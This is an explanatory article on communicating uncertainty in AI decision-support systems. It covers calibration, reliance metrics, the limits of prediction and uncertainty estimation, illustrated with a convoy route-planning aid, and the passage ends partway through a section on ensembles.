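# Communicating uncertainty to the users of AI decision-support systems

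## What an operator needs to know about uncertain advice

An AI decision-support system gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to an operator, who makes the decision. Clinicians use such systems in diagnosis, lenders use them to assess loan applications, and judges use them to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. The advice is sometimes wrong, and even sound advice can lead to a bad outcome. Designers therefore attach statements of uncertainty to it, such as a probability or a written warning. They hope that operators will then follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, observe that operators often cannot judge whether a recommendation is correct, and so follow wrong ones or override right ones. Whether a statement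 of uncertainty can help them depends first on what they are uncertain about.

### Kinds and sources of uncertainty

Suppose a route-planning aid recommends the northern of two roads to the commander of a supply convoy. The commander may face behaviour uncertainty, which means not knowing what the system will output or whether the output is correct. For example, the aid may have computed the travel times wrongly. The commander may also face context uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the developers tested the aid on mountain roads in heavy rain. Even if the aid is well tested and its recommendation is sound, there is still outcome uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the convoy will arrive on time.

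Whether a recommendation is the best option and whether it will turn out well are separate uncertainties. A convoy may take the better road and still arrive late because a truck breaks down, or take the worse road and arrive on time. An unexplained "80%" beside a recommended northern road is therefore ambiguous. It could be the chance that the northern road is the faster one, the chance of arriving on time, or the share of correct recommendations in tests on quite different roads. A commander who mistakes one for another will misjudge the risk even if the number is accurate.

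Researchers also sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that more data of the same kind would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's data or model, which more knowledge could reduce. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with house prices. An estate agent who has only sold rural homes has epistemic uncertainty about the price of a luxury city home, which experience with such homes would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for an agent with long experience, because buyers' tastes vary and sales records leave out features that make a house unusual.

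The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the system measures. Holstein and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of variables. Recording more features of each house may remove some of the apparent randomness, but it generally increases epistemic uncertainty because the model has more relationships to learn from the same number of examples.

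Both sources can lie behind any of the commander's doubts:

- **Behaviour.** If the aid's data include only a dozen trips over mountain roads, doubt about its recommendation is epistemic, and more trips would shrink it. If the data include thousands of trips, and the northern road was sometimes faster and sometimes slower on days with identical rainfall and traffic, the doubt is aleatoric. No aid that works from rainfall and traffic alone could be right every time.
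- **Context.** The aid may have no data on the road surface, so that nobody can tell whether today's road resembles the ones in the tests. A scout could settle that. Whether the rain will turn heavier than anything in the tests after the convoy has left is partly a matter of chance.
- **Outcome.** Travel times for heavy trucks may be missing from the data, and someone could supply them. A burst tyre is bad luck.

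Before setting out, a commander can try to reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, by sending a scout or asking for the missing figures. The main remedy for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, is to leave earlier.

### Calibration

A confidence figure is a system's stated probability that a particular recommendation is correct. The figures are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80 in 100 of all the recommendations given at 80% turn out right. Because calibration is a property of many recommendations, a single right or wrong one neither confirms nor refutes the figure. Engineers summarise the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in a single number, the calibration error.

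A calibrated figure need not be a useful one. Imagine that the aid is right on 80% of trips and displays "80%" on every trip. The display is perfectly calibrated, and it gives the commander no way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A second aid, also right on 80% of trips, displays 95% on two thirds of them and 50% on the rest, and these figures are calibrated too. Now the commander knows which recommendations need a second look. (How low the figure must fall before a second look is worth the delay depends on what each kind of mistake costs.)

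Calibration also may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. Confidence figures that matched observed frequencies on dry roads may not match them in a flood, and an operator can't tell from the figure alone whether it applies to the current conditions. Operators may also misread a correct figure. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) suggests that calibrated uncertainty can give people a hint of how predictable a model is, but also notes that people struggle to interpret uncertainty estimates.

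### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is an action. The distinction goes back to work on industrial and aircraft automation, above all *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where that person is uncertain and vulnerable. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

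Circumstances often keep operators from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether operators rely on a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may also accept a system's advice despite reservations about it. For example, a convoy commander with ten minutes to choose a road may follow an aid despite distrusting it. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

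The older literature uses different terminology, which can cause confusion. Lee and See write of "misuse" and "disuse" where later authors mostly write of "overreliance" and "underreliance". They also use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability, rather than the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An operator's trust can be well calibrated in their sense even if the system displays no probabilities.

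### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is an action, so an observer can count it. Suppose the commander makes 100 decisions with the aid's help, and its advice is right in 80.

| | Commander follows | Commander rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Underreliance is the share of right advice that the commander rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the commander follows, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Dividing those 15 mistakes by all 100 decisions would give a tolerable-sounding 15% and hide the fact that the commander caught only a quarter of the aid's errors.

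Many decisions concern a quantity, where "follow" and "reject" are too coarse. For these, researchers ask the operator for an estimate, show the advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the operator moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the commander first expects the trip to take 6 hours, the aid predicts 4, and the commander settles on 5.5, the weight is (5.5 − 6) / (4 − 6) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the commander ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the commander adopted it fully. Researchers usually restrict the measure to that range. Holstein and colleagues showed people a price range and treated its midpoint as the advice. They allowed values up to 1.2 because people who had never seen the midpoint could slightly overshoot it.

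This formula doesn't include the true answer. If the trip takes 6 hours, the commander got further from the truth by moving toward the advice. A low weight also doesn't always mean that someone rejected the advice. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment on house prices, people whose first estimate was already within the system's range gave the advice less weight, presumably because they saw little reason to change their estimate.

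Studies also differ in how they calculate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no settled set of measures. Their list of formulas divides both overreliance and underreliance by the number of decisions on which the person and the system initially disagreed, and it swaps the numerator and denominator of the weight-of-advice fraction. Anyone comparing percentages across papers has to check the formula behind each.

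### Why trust and total agreement are not enough

The commander followed the advice 87 times out of 100, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the commander followed it too often or not often enough. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate. Schoeffer and colleagues show why for decisions with two options. When advice is 70% accurate and the operator follows 70% of it, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the final decisions can be correct, depending on which recommendations the operator follows.

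The same reasoning applies to the convoy. With only two roads, rejecting wrong advice means taking the right road, so correct decisions are the right recommendations followed plus the wrong ones rejected. Three commanders could each follow the aid 87 times with these results:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
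| Best possible | 80 | 7 | 0% | 35% | 93 |
| The commander above | 72 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 77 |
| Worst possible | 67 | 20 | 16% | 100% | 67 |

Total agreement is the same in all three rows. A commander who picked at random which 87 recommendations to follow would expect about 72 correct decisions. The commander in the example made 77, which shows some ability to spot bad advice, but not enough to match the 80 that following every recommendation would have produced. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter.

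Separating right advice from wrong advice does not show what the operator would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that an operator who "follows" correct advice may already have held the same view. They therefore record the operator's decision before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the advice differs from it. Among cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the operator switches to the advice. Among cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the operator keeps the first decision.

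Suppose the commander had written down a choice before seeing each of the aid's recommendations, and 70 of the 100 choices were right, 60 of them in the 80 cases where the aid was right and 10 in the 20 cases where it was wrong. Suppose also that the commander never changed a choice that matched the recommendation. The commander then switched from a wrong choice to a correct recommendation in 12 of 20 cases, and kept a correct choice despite a wrong recommendation in 5 of 10. Of the 15 wrong recommendations that the commander followed, 10 matched a mistake the commander had already made, and the other 5 led the commander to abandon a correct choice. The overreliance rate of 75% counts both kinds of case.

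Trust ratings are an even worse measure of appropriate reliance, because they record one attitude toward the whole system, and appropriate reliance depends on which pieces of advice the operator follows. All three commanders in the table could give the aid the same trust rating, five out of seven. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

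In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, measuring trust and measuring how people used advice gave different results. The 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a system's advice, which was deliberately wrong half the time. For one group, the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the advice. Mean trust was practically the same in both groups, at 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale. Yet people switched to correct advice in 39% of cases with the highlighting, against 30% without, and resisted wrong advice about equally often (69% and 72%). The gain in switching only just reached statistical significance, so its size is uncertain, but a study that measured only trust would have missed it.

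There is a deeper objection to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice was right, and it applies to overreliance and underreliance too. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe two identical loan applications. The system gives the same advice on both and the lender follows it, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If "right" means that the advice turned out to be right, the lender relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases when the lender decided. Likewise, if the advice to the convoy is right only when the trucks arrive on time, a burst tyre turns good reliance into overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the operator follows the system in cases where it can be *expected* to do better than the operator would alone.

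By that standard, the commander, who is right 70% of the time, should on every trip follow an aid that is right 80% of the time, unless there is some way to tell the trips apart. This would produce 80 correct decisions, more than the 77 in the example, but an overreliance score of 100%. That seems a strong reason not to treat the overreliance rate as a grade. It is still a useful count of the aid's errors that went uncorrected, and it is easier to obtain than an expectation, which the operator may also get wrong.

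To do better than 80, the commander needs a way to tell in advance when the aid is likely to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure setting, which is usually accurate but errs on snow, so experienced photographers override it there and leave it on elsewhere. A confidence figure that drops on the trips where the aid tends to fail could help a commander who has never driven the road decide when to override it. If the errors are purely random, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, nothing can identify them in advance, and the operator should follow whichever is right more often, the aid or their own judgment.

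## Why the outcome of a command cannot be predicted perfectly

If the commander accepts the aid's recommendation and orders the convoy onto the northern road, nobody can be certain that it will arrive on time. A tyre may burst, but there are also more fundamental reasons, drawn from fields as different as mathematical logic and game theory. These arguments vary considerably in strength, and people often take them to prove more than they do.

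### Limits on checking programs

No one can write a program that checks every other program and correctly predicts whether it will ever make a particular mistake, such as recommending a closed road. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that this is impossible even for the simpler question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, which is called the halting problem.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has written a checker that is always right. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, which works like this:

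1. D receives the text of some program.
2. D asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers "stops", D loops forever. If the checker answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text, it loops forever if the checker outputs that D stops, and it stops if the checker outputs that D runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never recommending a closed road.

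Engineers can still verify a particular program despite both theorems. Suppose the aid ends with a short routine that compares the chosen road with a list of closed roads and displays nothing if it finds a match. If the rest of the software can't alter the routine or the list, engineers can prove in a few lines of logic that the aid will never display a road on the list, although this doesn't prove that the list is up to date.

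Both theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so in principle a checker could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. This is rarely practical, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Some writers draw much broader conclusions from results like these. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a talk from Australia's defence research agency, Reid uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to argue that prediction is paradoxical in general. That seems too strong, because the theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove about its own consistency and has no bearing on predicting whether trucks can get through mud.

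The computational argument matters most to people who must guarantee a system's behaviour before anyone uses it. The commander can already see what the aid has recommended, but doesn't know whether the recommendation is right, and that depends mostly on things outside the computer.

### Small errors that grow

Even someone who knows the exact rule that governs a system may be unable to predict it for long. The standard illustration is the logistic map, a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next:

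next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Here *x* is a number between 0 and 1 and *r* is a constant. There is no randomness in the rule. But at *r* = 4, two starting values that differ by only 0.001 soon lead to quite different results:

| Step | Starting at 0.200 | Starting at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
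| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |

The gap shrinks on some steps and grows sharply on others, but on average it doubles each step until it is about as large as the range of *x*. An error of 10^-10 in the starting value therefore grows to 2^33 × 10^-10, or about 0.86, after 33 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

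Weather is the best-known real case of this kind of sensitivity. According to *As good as it gets?*, a paper on the best achievable accuracy of predictions, it makes predicting the weather more than two weeks ahead virtually impossible. A commander planning a convoy a month ahead can't expect a reliable forecast of whether it will rain that day.

Sensitivity to small errors rules out precise long-range predictions, but accurate probabilities are still possible. The commander can find out how often it rains in that month, for example. Similarly, for almost any starting value of the logistic map, about 20% of steps land above 0.9 in the long run. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of this for every distant step will be calibrated, even without knowing which steps will land above 0.9.

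Small differences do not always have large effects. On an empty road, a truck that leaves a minute late arrives about a minute late. If it has to catch a ferry, that minute might delay it by the whole morning. Decision-support software can also have thresholds where a small difference changes the result. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a system that shows a green light when a reading is above 50% and a red light otherwise. If the reading hovers around 50%, tiny fluctuations switch the light back and forth. Designers can fix this by requiring a larger change before the light switches, but Larwood and colleagues note that this is not always possible.

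### Cases that look the same

Aleatoric uncertainty limits how accurately even the best possible software can predict. If the northern road was faster on 70 of 100 mornings with identical rainfall and traffic, the best rule for such mornings is to recommend that road, and the rule will be wrong 30 times in 100.

How much this matters in practice varies from task to task. The Fragile Families study followed thousands of families in 20 large American cities who had a child around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on an unusually large test concerning children's lives, in which 160 teams used the study's data to predict six life outcomes. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

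One of the outcomes was a child's average school grade at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age 9, and the known grades of 2,121 children to train their models on. The best model reached an R² of 0.19 on children not used to train it. An R² of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average grade for every child, and an R² of 1 means predicting every grade exactly. The best model's squared error was therefore 19% smaller than if it had always predicted the average, and its typical error was only about 10% smaller, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

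Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, investigated why the grade predictions were so poor. They begin by splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

Here *Y* is the child's actual grade, *X* is everything on record about the child, and *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in grades among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those children. In the terms used earlier, irreducible error is aleatoric and learning error is epistemic.

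The team then interviewed 40 of the families, and deliberately included many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. To avoid steering the conversation, the main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grade. The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the records ended. The model predicted 3.15 for a boy called Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75. During the term in question he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.
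- Some facts never entered the records. When Lola was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Lola's grade was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.
- Some questions were too coarse. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most distant answer available. In fact her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

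These explanations are plausible, but people can find a reason for almost any surprising result once they know about it. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error each source caused. The 81% of the variation in grades that the best model left unexplained includes learning error, so not all of it is irreducible. Lundberg and colleagues caution that a study of one outcome can't establish how predictable others are.

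Irreducible error, like aleatoric uncertainty in general, is irreducible only for a given set of facts. Records up to age 14 would have included some of the events that made the teams' predictions wrong, but not later ones.

### People who react

Opponents create a different problem because they can change their behaviour in response to the prediction. Suppose the two roads are equally good and raiders can watch only one. If the raiders learn that the aid always recommends the northern road on dry days, they will wait there on those days. The commander's best defence is to choose by tossing a coin. The raiders will then meet the convoy half the time, whichever road they watch. If they toss a coin too, the commander can't do better than half either. Neither side can then predict whether they will meet on a given day, even though both can calculate the probability exactly.

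Long before computers, the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that "the very nature of interaction is bound to make it unpredictable" (quoted in Reid). Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, adds that success in war depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as will and luck. He cites the Vietnam War, in which American decision-makers relied on statistics like enemy body counts and underestimated how long their opponents were willing to keep fighting. A support system given the same statistics might well have made the same mistake.

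A prediction can also change what it predicts even when no one is hostile. For example, the aid might publish a forecast of the share of drivers who will take the northern road. If all drivers avoid the road when the forecast is above 50% and take it otherwise, any forecast will be wrong. A forecast of 60% leads to 0% taking the road, and a forecast of 40% leads to 100%.

Whether a public forecast can be correct depends on how people respond to it. If drivers react more gradually, so that a forecast of 60% leads to an outcome of 40% and a forecast of 40% leads to 60%, the aid can publish 50% and be right. Correct public forecasts are therefore possible in some cases, but the forecaster has to predict the reactions too. Many decisions involve no such reaction. For example, detecting a fracture with radiology software doesn't change the fracture.

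Acting on a prediction also makes it harder to check. Suppose the aid warns of an ambush on the northern road, the convoy goes south, and nobody is attacked. The commander may never find out whether the warning was right, so they can't easily tell whether such warnings are calibrated.

### Situations that nobody listed

Engineers make most decisions about a system's behaviour at design time, before they know the situations in which people will use it. They can imagine many of these situations and simulate some, but the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog or a damaged bridge, give 1,048,576 combinations, and there may be other conditions that nobody thought of.

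Hospitals cannot perfectly predict the effect of a dose from an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) describes newer pumps that learn from past data whether a dose is safe. A patient may be connected to several pumps and treated by different clinicians. Even if each pump works as designed, that combination may not appear in the data the pumps learned from.

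Components can also affect one another in ways that nobody planned. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that hidden interactions within and between systems can produce feedback loops. For example, if two route-planning aids each send their convoy away from the road that the other has just made busy, both convoys may keep changing course.

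Designers need not list every situation to make a system safe. A rule like "stop if anything is in the way" covers countless situations if the sensors work. Designers can also restrict where people may use a system. Engineers call the conditions a system was built for its operational design domain. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system nears the edge of that domain, or a safety margin around the expected conditions. However, they say that the edge can be hard to detect, and that checking whether a domain is defined correctly is still an open research question. A system may therefore be operating outside its domain without any sign on the screen.

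### What clean tests leave open

Suppose the developers test the aid on 300 trips and it makes no serious mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trips are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)^300

An aid with a 1% failure rate would still complete 300 trips without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. When there are no failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

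By the same shortcut, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 82 years of testing at one trip a day. The aid's true failure rate could be far below 1%, but its 300 clean trips are too few to show whether it is. Developers who have other evidence, such as a proof that part of the software is correct, don't have to rely on the trials alone.

The bound also assumes that future trips are like the tested ones. If all 300 took place in summer, they provide little evidence about ice. Repeating one journey 300 times in a simulator is also of little use if the software does the same thing every time. A simulator can run thousands of varied journeys overnight, but only with hazards that someone built into it or that arise from those hazards. Reid complains that simulations for autonomous systems typically leave out the unexpected, which is what developers need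 to learn about.

### Different answers to the same question

The aid described so far gives the same advice whenever it receives the same information. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often give different answers to the same input. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference, such as "withdraw" instead of "hold", can change the rest of the answer.

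Larwood and colleagues measure a system's variability by how constant its response is when it repeatedly receives the same input. They distinguish variability from instability, in which a small change to the input greatly changes the output. Both would look much the same to an air traffic controller whose screen keeps showing a new landing order, but the remedies differ. Ignoring small changes in the input may steady an unstable system, but it doesn't reduce variability caused by random choices inside the system.

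Even when a system usually gives the same recommendation, two users can often get different ones. Suppose a medical assistant built on a language model recommends admitting a patient on 70% of runs and sending the patient home on the other 30%. Two doctors who each ask once will get different recommendations with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A doctor who asks only once has no sign that the other recommendation was possible.

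Developers can reduce this by making the model always choose the most probable next piece of text. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic may still tip a close choice one way or the other. Larwood and colleagues also point out that some systems carry information over from earlier inputs, so that asking again can itself change the answer. (Some methods put the variation to use and estimate a model's uncertainty from the spread of its answers.)

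A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If a patient has a heart condition that isn't in the notes, the assistant could make the same bad recommendation to send the patient home on all 100 runs.

### From a command to its result

Each of these problems can upset a different step between the commander's order and the convoy's arrival. Suppose that:

- the probability that the aid's advice is sound is 0.95
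- if the advice is sound, the probability that conditions on the road match those the aid assumed is 0.90
- if both of these hold, the probability that the trip succeeds is 0.80.

The probability that everything goes to plan is then:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

or about 68%. A screen that displays only "95%" next to the northern road would be accurate about the advice and badly misleading about the trip.

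The second and third numbers have to be conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier steps went well. If the commander took the 0.80 from the record of all past trips, including those in unexpected conditions, the calculation would count those conditions twice and the result would be too low.

The probability that the convoy arrives on time is somewhat higher than 68%, because it might do so by luck even if the advice is unsound or conditions differ. At least one of these happens with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the convoy still arrives on time in 40% of those cases, this adds about 6 percentage points, for a total of 74%. Operators who look only at results will credit the aid with some of these lucky arrivals.

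Making the advice perfectly sound would raise the chance of success only from 68% to 72%. Improving the last step from 0.80 to 0.90, perhaps by adding a spare truck, would raise it to 77%. A commander with limited time might therefore do better to prepare for breakdowns than to double-check the aid's advice.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are rarely so easy to obtain. The last is often the hardest to obtain, because someone has to define success before anyone can estimate its probability. A convoy has a deadline, but larger operations may have no such clear measure of success. Renic asks what success would mean for Ukraine in its war with Russia. It could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. These outcomes have different probabilities, so a system's single "chance of success" figure assumes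 one definition of success, perhaps without the operator noticing.

### UNIDIR's account of predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR report, is the most sustained attempt to say what predictability means for military AI. It starts from the idea that a system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand, and it treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. In the convoy example, an aid that always recommends the northern road is predictable even if nobody knows why it does so, while an aid that explains each choice clearly may still surprise the commander tomorrow.

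Spazian and colleagues, who summarise his findings, write that predictability changes and can't be measured universally. It depends on the system's surroundings and the people trying to understand it, as well as the system itself. An officer who has used the aid for two years on dry valley roads may predict its recommendations well. A new officer might not, and both might struggle to in the mountains in winter. If that is right, a manufacturer can't test an aid once and certify it as "95% predictable" for every user.

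Spazian and colleagues also describe autonomous weapons as inherently unpredictable. This is harder to accept as a general statement, and they soften it in their own summary, where they conclude that systems with limited autonomy could be feasible and lawful for particular tasks under particular conditions. Whether a system is predictable enough seems to depend a great deal on how narrowly its users confine it. They are also writing about weapons that can act by themselves, whereas with decision support a person can still refuse the advice.

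A later study by Holland Michel, *Known Unknowns* (2021), is about the data such systems depend on. In announcing it, UNIDIR wrote that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". In the same way, an insurer can be sure that some houses in a city will burn down this year without knowing which. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the problems that may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

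Spazian and colleagues observe that this makes it hard to assign responsibility. It may be impossible to hold someone responsible for a particular fault that nobody could have anticipated, but everyone involved knew that some faults would occur, which may itself be a reason to expect harm. A commander who knows that the aid sometimes fails without warning can't be blamed for not predicting when, but can reasonably be asked whether the convoy had a plan for such failures.

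### If forecasts keep improving

People have often declared something unpredictable shortly before somebody predicted it, which is some reason to doubt such claims. The poor results of the Fragile Families challenge do not show that better methods would also fail, because nobody knows how much of the error was learning error. In some tasks, the missing information may turn out to be easy to collect.

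But steady improvement doesn't imply that the error will reach zero. Suppose an aid is wrong on 30% of trips, and it could learn to avoid two-thirds of those errors with more data. If each new version halves the avoidable errors that remain, the error rate falls from 30% to 20%, then to 15%, then to 12.5%. Each version is better than the last, but none will get below 10% unless the developers give the aid new kinds of information.

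New kinds of information also give the model more to learn, and the number of quantities it must estimate grows quickly. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 facts about each child to 1,000, a model that considered only single facts and pairs of facts would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children. Adding more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Lundberg and colleagues explain that collecting both more cases and more facts can therefore make predictions better or worse.

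Lundberg and colleagues expect some tasks to be easier, such as predicting over a very short period or predicting outcomes whose past values predict them well. A travel-time estimate for the next ten minutes may be nearly perfect. Such accuracy is valuable even though some error remains. Smith describes how regulators of complex systems stopped demanding absolute certainty and now set a threshold of acceptable risk. A hospital, for example, can use a pump that sometimes fails, as long as it fails rarely enough and staff know what to do when it does.

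## How a system estimates its own uncertainty

To decide whether a system fails rarely enough, someone has to estimate how often it fails. An operator needs a more specific estimate of how likely the current recommendation is to be wrong. Developers can produce this estimate in several ways, but each estimate is itself a prediction from limited data and can also be wrong.

### Output probabilities

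Suppose the convoy's lead truck carries a camera, and software labels each vehicle ahead as a truck, a bus or a tank. Engineers call software that picks from a fixed list of labels a classifier. Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled examples. For each picture, the network computes a score for every label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

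probability of a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

If the scores are 3 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for tank, their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by the total, 23.8, gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the screen displays "truck, 84%".

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network is right on 84% of the pictures to which it assigns a probability of 84%. A large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, which pushes its probabilities toward 100%, and then make many more mistakes on new pictures. Softmax also divides 100% among the labels on its list, so if "tractor" is not on the list, the network will still label a tractor as something else, such as a truck, a bus or a tank.

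Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, used raw probabilities of this kind in an experiment. They showed people 32 pictures of plants and animals with an image classifier's five most probable labels. The top label was right for 19 pictures, and for 5 pictures the right label was not among the five at all. (The pictures came from a small published set, so these numbers don't give the classifier's general accuracy.)

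### Measuring and correcting the figures

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence figures. In each group, they compare the average figure with the share of predictions that were right. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose the camera's software labels 100 pictures:

| Confidence | Pictures | Right | Share right | Gap |
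|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 |

expected calibration error = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07

The error depends on how the pictures are grouped. With all 100 in a single group, the average confidence is 76% and 73% of the labels are right, so the error falls to 0.03 because overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 50% partly cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

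A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that the figures are useful. The route-planning aid that always displayed 80% and the one that displayed either 95% or 50% both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), distinguishes them. Lower scores are better, and the uninformative aid, which always displayed 80%, scores 0.16, while the other scores about 0.115.

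Developers can correct miscalibrated figures with held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. *Histogram binning* replaces each figure with the share of right answers in its group, so pictures at 90% in the table would display 80%. *Temperature scaling* divides every score by the single number that makes the probabilities best fit the held-out data. Dividing the scores of 3, 1 and 0 by 2 changes the probabilities from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists both methods among the usual corrections.

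Temperature scaling never changes which label ranks first, so it can't correct a wrong label. It also doesn't show the commander why the confidence figure is low. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) consider it a strong correction that needs almost no extra computation, but say it works only under conditions like those in the held-out data.

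### Disagreement between networks

A figure of 50% for "tank" could mean that the picture is blurred or that the network has seen few such vehicles. To separate the two, developers can train several networks, often five, from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. This is an ensemble. Two pictures can have the same average for quite different reasons:

| Picture | Probability of "tank" from each network | Average |
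|---|---|---|
| Common vehicle, blurred | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% |
| Rare vehicle, sharp | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 50% |

The usual way to measure the difference uses entropy, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally probable:

epistemic part = entropy of the average − average entropy of the separate networks

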